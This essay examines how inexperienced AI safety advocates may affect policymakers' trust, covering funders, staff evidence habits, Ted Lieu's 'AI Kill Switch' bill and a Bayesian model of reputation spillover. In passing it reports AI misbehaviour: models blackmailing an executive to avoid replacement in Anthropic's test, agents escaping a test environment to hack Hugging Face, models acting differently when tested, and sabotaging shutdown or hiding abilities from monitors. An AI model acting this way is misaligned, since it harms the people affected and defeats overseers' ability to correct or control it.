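# How Inexperienced Advocates Can Damage the Credibility of AI Risk Concerns with Policymakers

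## Who warns policymakers about AI risk, and what it means to lose credibility

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* describes the scenarios that people in Silicon Valley fear most. AI systems might learn to improve themselves automatically. Software agents might escape their constraints and finish a task in a way nobody intended. Criminals or reckless governments might use AI to make deadly pathogens. Some who give these warnings put the chance of civilisation ending at about 10 percent. Many computer scientists think the warnings are inflated, and there is no past case that could settle the dispute.

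Since about 2022, a growing number of people, many of whom had never worked in politics, have warned legislators and officials about AI risk. Some funders, officials and fellow advocates think the newcomers' mistakes make the whole concern easier to dismiss. They may be right, but people also say this sort of thing after losing a political fight. Testing the claim requires knowing who the advocates are and what credibility they are supposed to have lost.

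### The people who bring the warning

An "AI safety advocate" is anyone, paid or unpaid, who tries to persuade policymakers to act on catastrophic AI risk. Advocates usually meet with a staffer, an employee of a legislator or committee who checks their claims and drafts text.

Volunteers are the least experienced group. PauseAI US, which wants a treaty banning AI more capable than humans until someone knows how to control it, had more than 15 local groups by 2025. Its volunteers call their representatives and visit district offices. Together with its Washington staff, they had held over 100 meetings with policymakers.

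Paid advocacy groups differ in their origins and in where they work. Encode, which began among students, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The Secure AI Project works on bills in state legislatures. The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress under Mark Beall, who spent more than a decade at the Defense Department. People in the field disagree about how inexperienced its advocates are. Some say that most paid advocates have ten years or more of experience, and that there are too few ways for beginners to start.

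Think tanks mostly supply written proposals. A typical example is *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress in Washington. Each recommendation had to pass five tests, one of which was low cost if the feared risk never arrives. Fellows work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term while an outside body pays their salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), for example, trains technology fellows and places them in Washington.

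AI companies are in an awkward position because their executives warn of catastrophe while their lobbyists bargain over the rules. They also spend on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes two rival super PAC networks. Public First, which favours stricter rules, has ties to the AI company Anthropic. Leading the Future, which takes the industry's side, receives money from the investor Marc Andreessen and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

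### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and it has been a main source of money and people for AI safety. AFP traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to give up comforts to save a life abroad, because distance should make no difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to measure what charities achieve, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. The movement's three large causes became global poverty, farm animals and global catastrophe. Concern about AI entered as part of the third, partly through longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be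 a top priority) and partly through the neighbouring "rationalist" community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of superintelligent AI since the 2000s.

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, so critics can attribute any adherent's opinion to all the others, and nobody has the authority to disown it. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects to treating the movement and AI safety as the same thing. He concedes that AI currently gets the most emphasis, but says global health has received much more of the money for years. Also, not every AI safety advocate is an effective altruist.

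*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey about effective altruism in which the average age was 32.4 and about 70 percent of respondents leaned left. Few of the respondents have ever lobbied anyone, but the figures give some idea of the pool from which advocates come.

The two fortunes that matter most are those of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began funding AI safety in 2015, and by the time it changed its name it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* has since put their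 giving above $5 billion. The AI share is much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments for 2024, for technical safety, security and building up the field. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more willing to fund outright lobbying. A staffer who looks up Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety will find that Tallinn's fund has funded both.

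The funders and the companies also have personal ties. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, says he is not part of EA.

### From 2022 to late 2026

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, disgracing its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, then the public face of EA, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September. Donald Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* recounts that he signed another order that December aimed at preemption, which means displacing state AI laws with federal authority. In July 2026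 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking governments to slow the most advanced work. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned, and Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for a global slowdown. The Trump administration next began a campaign against EA, and later that month Trump and the large AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact of 308 words. In November the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Trump could still veto any strong law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* calculates that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and that the Democrats will have about 56 and 250.

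### Credibility and four ways of losing it

Credibility here means a policymaker's willingness to act on a claim that he or she cannot check. A staffer can check whether a bill exists or what an agency's budget was last year, but has to rely on the person making the claim when the question is whether an AI system two generations from now will deceive the people testing it. Acting on a claim can mean something small, such as taking a second meeting, asking a question at a hearing, or adding a sentence to a draft.

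Credibility, as defined here, is only one influence on how policymakers respond to a warning. Legislators sometimes act on a warning without trusting the person who brings it. After the 2026 elections, several Democrats told Miller and colleagues that they meant to use their new power against the technology billionaires, and a member with that goal might well vote for an AI safety bill without considering human extinction. Policymakers can also dismiss a warning for reasons unrelated to the person who brings it. Sanger and Volz write that when a reporter asked Trump that September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to extinction, he answered that he had none and that his concern was failing to "win AI", with China the rival he had in mind. A better-mannered advocate probably would not have changed that answer. Whether advocates win or lose is therefore weak evidence of whether policymakers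 found them credible.

Talk of "damage to the cause" tends to run together four kinds of loss that differ in size and in how long they last.

The smallest loss of credibility is when one person loses access. Their calls go unanswered, and someone else has to take the next meeting. This can happen even to the head of one of the world's leading AI companies. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House officials advised against a meeting between Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the president because, in one official's words, "Dario's a little too weird".

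An organisation can also lose its standing with policymakers' offices or its own donors, as the Center for AI Policy did before it ran out of money in 2025. This is worse than an individual advocate losing standing because the organisation's relationships and unfinished drafts are lost too, though other groups can take up some of the work.

People in the field fear the third kind most. A policymaker has a bad experience with one advocate and then believes the next one less, though the next one has done nothing wrong. Credibility spillover here means any change in how much policymakers believe one advocate that results from another advocate's conduct. It can raise or lower credibility, and it leaves little evidence because an office that has stopped listening to a whole cause has no reason to announce it.

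Finally, opponents can gain a lasting line of attack. Almost four years after FTX failed, the Trump adviser who wrote a memo against EA for circulation in the White House still made a point of mentioning Bankman-Fried. Such attacks work on people who have never met an advocate, and any opponent can easily reuse them. But they don't necessarily make people doubt the danger. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll, taken after the administration's campaign had begun, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Members of Congress may see the risk differently from the public, however, and the poll can't show what the figure would have been without the campaign.

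### Why the field worries, and how to test the worry

The case for caution is that failed advocacy can leave things worse than before, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes effort. People in the field generally give two reasons. Advocates may polarise the issue, so that one party opposes AI safety because the other supports it. Or they may lock in a bad policy, since Congress seldom repeals a statute outright. Think tanks also worry about locking in bad policy. Fist and colleagues want some preparation now, partly because a backlash against AI could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They also warn against setting up any new regulator that others could easily misuse.

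Staffers also have limited time for AI, so a weak advocate may take up time that a strong one needed. Funders have acted on this kind of reasoning by holding advocacy groups to a high bar. Rough estimates from 2025 put direct lobbying at 2 or 3 percent of all AI safety spending, though the share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. Fear of backfire is only part of the explanation, because US tax law gives donors no deduction for gifts to groups whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations cannot fund such groups at all.

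Defenders of advocacy reply that AI was going to become a partisan issue whether or not anyone lobbied about extinction, and that advocacy only determines whether informed people take part in the debate. They add that legislators who are unsure about a law can give it an expiry date. They answer the concern about scarce time by saying that a staffer who found one meeting on AI interesting may want another.

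The asymmetry is also weaker evidence against beginners than people who cite it suppose, because it shows only that advocacy is riskier than research, not that inexperienced advocates create the risk. Locking in a bad law requires getting it passed, which takes skill, and a clumsy volunteer is very unlikely to manage it. Novices could more plausibly be blamed for polarisation, though two well-funded super PACs with professional staff could presumably produce plenty of it on their own.

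Each case therefore needs three questions.

1. Was there an error?
2. Did inexperience cause it?
3. Did any policymaker's conduct change as a result?

An error means something the advocate could have known was wrong at the time, such as a false statement, a misread procedure or an undisclosed donor. Unpopular opinions and lost votes don't count. The timing matters because the evidence has changed. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, calls the movement dangerous as well as admirable, but acknowledges that many recent incidents resemble scenarios on EA blogs from years ago. A forecast that sounded wild to a staffer in 2023 may have been a fair reading of thin evidence, or an exaggeration that later events happened to support.

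Some attacks on advocates don't depend on any mistake, so better training would not prevent them. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, cites as evidence of a premeditated effort that one organiser of the July 2026 letter had held an account on an EA forum since 2015 and had spoken at an EA conference in 2016.

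For the second question, a mistake is due to inexperience if a seasoned lobbyist in the same position would probably have avoided it. This clearly includes a beginner sending a bill to the wrong committee, but excludes fraud and a company's decision to press its own interests.

The third question is the hardest to answer. Good evidence would be a cancelled meeting, a clause removed from a draft or a changed vote, together with some sign of the reason. Scorn from an official who already opposed regulation is weak evidence, because the official may only be using the error as a pretext. Staffers rarely tell an advocate why they have stopped replying, so evidence is missing in many cases, and its absence is a poor reason to conclude that no harm was done.

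## What legislative staff accept as evidence for a danger that has not yet happened

### How a warning moves through an office

Junior staff are usually the first people in a congressional office to hear a warning about AI. An intern or junior assistant takes the call and logs it. If the caller wants a meeting, the request generally goes to a legislative assistant, who covers several policy subjects and is often only a few years out of university. The legislative director, who oversees the member's policy work, and the chief of staff hear about a small share of these meetings, and the member hears about even fewer. Committees have their own staff, who know their subjects better and draft more of the legislation.

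Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that a legislative staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for any one AI safety proposal. He assumed that a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six subjects, which leaves 500 hours for technology and telecommunications. If that subject contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 AI proposals are circulating, each gets one hour. He then reduced that hour to allow for interruptions. The inputs are round guesses, and no staffer divides time so evenly. Most proposals probably get no time and a few get days, so a great deal depends on whether the first few minutes go well.

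Staffers can't judge a forecast about future AI systems in a twenty-minute meeting, so they check what they can, such as whether the visitor lives in the district, who pays for the visit, and which other groups support the idea. They can also send questions to the Congressional Research Service. But Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the technology assessments that the Government Accountability Office now produces take too long to help a staffer who has a meeting that week.

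One advocate held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Many staffers were curious and had no settled view, and many asked for draft legislation. They wanted a short text they could edit or discard, and were annoyed when a visitor brought a new problem and expected them to solve it. The advocate mentioned loss of control over AI as one item in a longer list of threats. The advocate thought the meetings mainly made AI a higher priority for each office, but that may be optimistic. Staffers are practiced at looking interested, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence that anyone believed the warning.

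A staffer who believes a warning about AI still has to give the member a reason to act. The member will want to know what harm the bill would prevent, who will fight it, whether anyone from the other party will sign on, and whether voters care. Few members want to work on a bill that looks certain to fail. According to Sanger and Volz, until September 2026 many lawmakers noticed AI mainly because their constituents were angry about data centres. An office could find a warning about catastrophe plausible and still give priority to complaints about data centres.

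### What studies of congressional staff have found

The most useful research on how staffers handle evidence is about subjects other than AI. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment with 96 congressional offices. They offered some of the offices help from child and family policy researchers trained to answer each office's questions. Compared with the control group, those offices later rated research as more useful for understanding issues and introduced more legislation that drew on it. The experiment shows that personal contact can change what goes into a bill, but not whether the bills were any better. There are also decades of data on child welfare and no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

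Staffers also have to judge what voters want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked senior staffers to estimate support in their own districts or states for five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Staffers in both parties were often far off, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors. Only 101 people answered, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but the result suggests that the groups who visit an office influence what staffers think the public wants as well as their views on policy.

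The parties also use research differently. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, examined congressional committee documents and think tank reports going back to the 1990s. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and the two sides seldom cited the same papers. An advocate who brings the same studies to every office is probably making a mistake, though an experienced university lobbyist might make it too.

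### Five kinds of evidence and the objections to them

Advocates have offered staffers roughly five kinds of evidence for catastrophic AI risk. No study has ranked them by how well they persuade, so the order below, from strongest to weakest, is a judgement based on how much of each a busy staffer could verify.

Legislative staff accept incidents most readily because they have a date and a victim. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, told Sanger and Volz that the Hugging Face hack was "a real warning sign". But an incident may not show what the advocate says it shows. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the hack in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it", though he accepts that it raised real security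 concerns. A staffer could add that a break-in at a software company is very different from human extinction, and that an advocate needs a further argument to connect the two.

The next kind of evidence is a test that other people can repeat. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. The researchers published their code, so a sceptic with technical help can check the result. But they had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts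 led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A good result can therefore mislead too, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it.

Surveys of experts appeal largely because they are easy to summarise in a meeting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, their answers varied noticeably with the wording, and people who build AI systems have no special record of predicting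 what societies will do with them.

Probability estimates from individuals are even harder to defend in a short meeting. Sanger and Volz report that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), recently put the chance of mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent. A staffer may well ask why it isn't 1 percent or 40. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events) gave 0.38 percent. The two groups then exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

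In a world of about 8 billion people, a 3 percent chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38 percent chance means about 30 million. Either figure would put extinction ahead of nearly every other issue a legislator handles, so an eightfold disagreement about the probability barely changes the recommendation. A staffer may reasonably suspect that the argument depends entirely on the stakes and that the probability is included only for appearance.

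Staff give the least weight to thought experiments. In the best known, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole planet into them. These stories can explain why a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone, but they aren't evidence that it will happen, and a staffer who has never studied the subject is likely to hear them as science fiction.

The most persuasive evidence is not always the most relevant. A past incident is easy to verify, but a danger that first appears at full scale would give advocates no smaller incidents to cite. Tests and theory may be the only evidence of such a danger before it happens.

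### Whether governments should wait for better evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case against using extinction probabilities in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They start from the premise that when a democratic government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine. They then ask where a trustworthy probability of extinction could come from.

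- Past cases. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them. No species has ever built a machine more capable than itself, and comparisons with, say, humans displacing other animals are too loose to yield a number.
- Theory. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how advanced AI would behave or how societies would respond.
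- Judgement. Good forecasters earn trust when others can score their predictions. Nobody has a scored record on extinction, and for very rare events it would take an impossibly long record to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers, but not that they should ignore AI risk. They favour measures that make sense to people with very different estimates of the risk.

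The point about probabilities is hard to answer, and the tournament result supports it. The premise about legitimacy is easier to dispute, because governments often act on judgements that citizens can't inspect, particularly in defence. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", which held after the September 11 attacks that even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon required action, because the consequences would be so terrible. Hubinger's estimate would more than meet that standard. But citing the doctrine is risky for an advocate, since critics blame the same reasoning for the invasion of Iraq.

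Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that weak evidence does not by itself justify waiting to regulate, so their argument does not depend on good probability estimates. First, the available evidence depends on who collects it. AI companies control access to their models and choose much of what they publish, and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure before harms that are spread out or new. Second, tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Third, some rules impose little burden and also produce information, such as requirements to register large models, document risks or report incidents. The paper lists 15 such aims. If legislators demand strong evidence before passing even these rules, they may never get it.

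The tobacco comparison is limited because researchers had solid studies linking smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the companies were disputing those findings. No comparable findings exist for AI catastrophe, and a delay can't be judged the same way when the danger itself is in doubt. Inexpensive rules may also have hidden drawbacks. Thierer argues in Reason that companies tend to aim only for the legal minimum, which would leave "a sort of false baseline of safety". Neither objection refutes the claim that rules can generate evidence, which doesn't depend on the tobacco comparison.

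The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to costly restrictions that only a high estimate of extinction risk could justify, while Casper and his co-authors mainly defend disclosure. A legislator could accept both arguments, vote for incident reporting and vote against a licensing scheme. The papers do disagree over expensive measures such as licences, limits on computing power or a pause. For those, an advocate has to persuade a staffer that the danger is large, and promising that the rule will produce useful data isn't enough.

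*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), an article in *Science*, argues that evidence should guide AI rules and that the rules should help produce evidence through testing before release, more openness from developers, and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, addresses dangers that haven't happened yet. It accepts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. A sceptic can reply that physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands future AI. Still, the approach led to SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which requires large developers to publish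 their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Bengio's group calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or be unprepared for the harm if they wait. The phrase accurately describes a staffer's position but doesn't help much with deciding what to do on a given bill.

### What changed Ted Lieu's mind

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, has described a steadier position on AI than his two apparent reversals suggest. He was alarmed in 2023 and unconvinced in 2024, and in July 2026 he sponsored a bill that would let the government order an AI system shut down.

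Lieu's *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) illustrates AI's harms with a multicar crash that involved Tesla's self-driving software, social media algorithms that radicalise people, and facial recognition that works less well on darker skin. Lieu wanted a federal agency for AI, but he thought Congress would never create one in a single step, so he proposed a commission to recommend how it should work. The article doesn't mention extinction. That May, however, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though signing such a statement commits a legislator to very little.

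By 2024 Lieu was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and companies were working hard to give Congress what ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes as education from a corporate perspective. Lieu told a reporter that fear of frontier models, the most capable ones, might be justified but wasn't enough for legislation. Before writing a law, he wanted to know what danger it was supposed to prevent. He was asking advocates for a specific harm, much as the staffers in the 2023 meetings had asked for specific text. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, was more dismissive and said that the possible harms of AI did not include an army of evil robots. Lieu still supported work on safety, and in an interview with Axios (2025) he said that Congress could fund the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced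 models, and so oblige the executive branch to keep it running.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the hack as a reason for urgency. Reason reports that some critics called the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

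The Hugging Face break-in can't have led Lieu to write the bill unless he had private information, and there is no evidence that he did. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models on July 21. The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026) reports that Lieu was already telling an interviewer on July 15 that he was "still freaked out" and that AI had advanced much faster than he had thought possible.

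A better candidate is the export control directive that the Commerce Department issued on June 12, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. In his August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that wasn't designed for AI emergencies, and that it had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. He had also cited White House restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic when he announced the bill. If this is what moved him, he was persuaded by a visible gap in the government's powers that a bill could fill. But this is an inference, since he doesn't mention his 2024 doubts in the op-ed. His own experiments with AI agents may have mattered too. He set up a separate email account for one agent because he couldn't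 predict what it would do with his real account.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the events that would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to act. They include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend. The response must be proportionate, and a company can appeal. A staffer who gives no weight to extinction could still defend including each of these events.

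Lieu's op-ed takes the same approach. He compares the power to shut down an AI system to food recalls and jet ski cut-off switches, and gives no probability of catastrophe. He also cites polling in which 86 percent of voters want companies to keep that power. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, backed the bill from the day it launched. This matches what members usually need: a familiar precedent, public support, a co-sponsor from the other party and organised allies.

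The Hugging Face incident helped him promote a bill that already existed. On August 6, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, he said in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that continuing hacks made the bill urgent. In the op-ed he also concludes that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task", which is more than the incident can support. OpenAI had said that the evaluation prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks, so a careful staffer would want to know how the same models behave when nobody has asked them to hack anything. The test environment's failure to contain the models is a better argument for his bill because it is much harder to dismiss.

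Even so, the bill might not have applied to the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended once the agents got out. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the exception still applied.

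A staffer who read only the press coverage would probably assume the bill was a response to the hack and would cover the next one. Checking both assumptions means reading 15 pages of draft text and comparing a few dates, which is hard to fit into the 20 to 30 minutes Green-Lowe estimates. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

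## How one advocate's mistake affects whether others are believed

A staffer who can't verify a forecast about AI has to judge the person presenting it. The staffer often knows little about that person except their cause, and may have only their experience with the last advocate for that cause to go on.

### Lobbying as information from an interested party

Economists treat this kind of lobbying as a group giving a policymaker information they need, but with a motive to distort it because the group wants a particular decision. Potters and van Winden (1992), in *Lobbying and asymmetric information*, modelled this as a game in which the policymaker fully understands the group's reasons to exaggerate or hide things. They found that when the two sides' interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform the policymaker only if the group has to give something up to send its message and wants the policy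 more when the facts support it.

If warning policymakers about AI took no money or effort, and every group gained as much from a false alarm as from a true one, all of them would warn constantly and a sensible staffer would ignore them. When a warning does take money or effort, groups with little at stake stay away, so the staffer learns something from the fact that a group came at all. In the model, the policymaker's behaviour changes in response to the character of the group rather than the content of its message.

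A volunteer who takes unpaid leave to visit Washington has paid such a cost, which is decent evidence of sincerity. But the model assumes that the group knows the truth and might hide it, whereas many AI safety advocates believe what they say and could be wrong. Someone who wrongly expected a catastrophe would make the same trip. The staffer also has to judge the visitor's competence, which the cost of the trip doesn't show.

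Staffers can sometimes check a claim themselves. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, describes politicians who weigh the effort of checking against relying on a lobbyist who may already know the answer. Most offices will rely on someone else for forecasts about AI.

### How newcomers inherit a reputation

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1993) defines a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. He shows that this reputation matters only when outsiders see individual behaviour imperfectly. Outsiders who knew everyone's full record would not need to judge anyone by their group, and members would have no reason to protect their own record if outsiders knew nothing about it.

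Tirole's main example is corruption. An employer hires people who are always honest, people who always cheat, and opportunists who cheat when the gain outweighs the damage to their reputation. The employer sees only part of each person's record. Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period. The people who cheated now have worse records and less to gain from honesty, so they keep cheating. Employers can't tell new arrivals apart from them and distrust both, so some new arrivals decide that honesty is no longer worthwhile. In his example, the group stays corrupt long after the original offenders have left.

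New AI safety advocates are fairly likely to inherit suspicion caused by earlier advocates' mistakes, but that suspicion probably isn't permanent. A newcomer whom staffers distrust gains nothing by being careless, and can prepare better or work under another name.

Advocates differ in how much they personally have to lose. A professional lobbyist expects to return to the same offices for years. During the scandal over the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, a former lobbyist named Brouillette told colleagues that "your reputation is the only thing you have", according to Roll Call's *How Not to Get ‘Abramoffed’* (2005). A volunteer who visits Congress once a year has much less at stake personally, though they may care a great deal about the cause.

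### A worked illustration

A small calculation can show how much one bad visit might matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a staffer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some AI danger is real. Reliable advocates warn about it 80 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. Unreliable advocates warn about it 80 percent of the time either way, so their warnings carry no information. The staffer can't tell which kind of advocate is visiting, but thinks 90 percent of advocates are reliable.

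The chance of hearing an alarm when there is no danger is then an average over the two kinds of advocate:

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the staffer's belief after an alarm:

belief = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior chance that the danger is real, h is the chance of an alarm if it is real, and f is the chance of an alarm if it isn't. With these numbers:

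(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.17) = 0.16 / 0.296 = 0.54

The alarm raises the staffer's belief from 20 to 54 percent. The belief would rise to 67 percent if the staffer were certain that every advocate was reliable, and would stay at 20 percent if the staffer thought they were all unreliable.

If a visitor then turns out to be unreliable, the effect on the staffer's 90 percent depends on how much experience it is based on. If it is based on the equivalent of ten past contacts, nine good and one bad, the new visitor lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82 percent. If it is based on the equivalent of only two contacts, 1.8 good and 0.2 bad, the new visitor lowers it to 1.8 out of 3, or 60 percent. (The fractional contacts only measure how firmly the staffer holds the opinion.) Putting the new shares through the same two steps gives the following results.

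| Staffer's situation | Share thought reliable | Chance of an alarm without danger | Belief after the next alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad visit | 90% | 17% | 54% |
| After it, with ten past contacts | 82% | 23% | 47% |
| After it, with two past contacts | 60% | 38% | 34% |

The next advocate has done nothing wrong, but one staffer's belief in their alarm is about 7 percentage points lower and the other's is about 20 points lower. Either staffer would need to meet nine reliable advocates in a row to get back to 90 percent. A good visit also raises belief less than a bad one lowers it. If the staffer with two past contacts had met a reliable visitor instead, their belief in the next alarm would have been 58 percent, only 4 points higher than before. This is rational, because someone who already expects good conduct learns little from seeing it.

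Even in the worst row of the table, the staffer is more worried after the alarm than before it. An unreliable visitor weakens later warnings but doesn't turn them into evidence that the danger isn't real. An irritated staffer might treat them as such evidence, though the arithmetic doesn't support doing so.

The illustration oversimplifies by assuming the staffer finds out that the visitor was unreliable. It may be decades before anyone knows whether a warning of catastrophe was a false alarm. The staffer is more likely to notice a smaller error, such as a wrong date or a misquoted bill. The staffer then has to guess what that error implies about the visitor's grasp of AI, and it may imply very little.

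### When the damage spreads and when it stops

The table shows the effect of limited experience most clearly. One bad visit can do the most harm in offices that have rarely dealt with AI, which are also the offices advocates most want to reach. An office can become more vulnerable again when an experienced staffer leaves, because the replacement may start from two contacts instead of ten.

The damage also depends on a shared label, such as "AI safety" or "effective altruist", leading the staffer to see two visitors as the same kind of person. If the staffer with two past contacts gave the bad visit only half weight when judging the next advocate, the share thought reliable would fall to 72 percent instead of 60, and the next alarm would yield 40 percent instead of 34. Advocates don't fully control their labels. In the extreme case, the collapse of FTX, fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange became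 a reason to doubt people who worked on AI.

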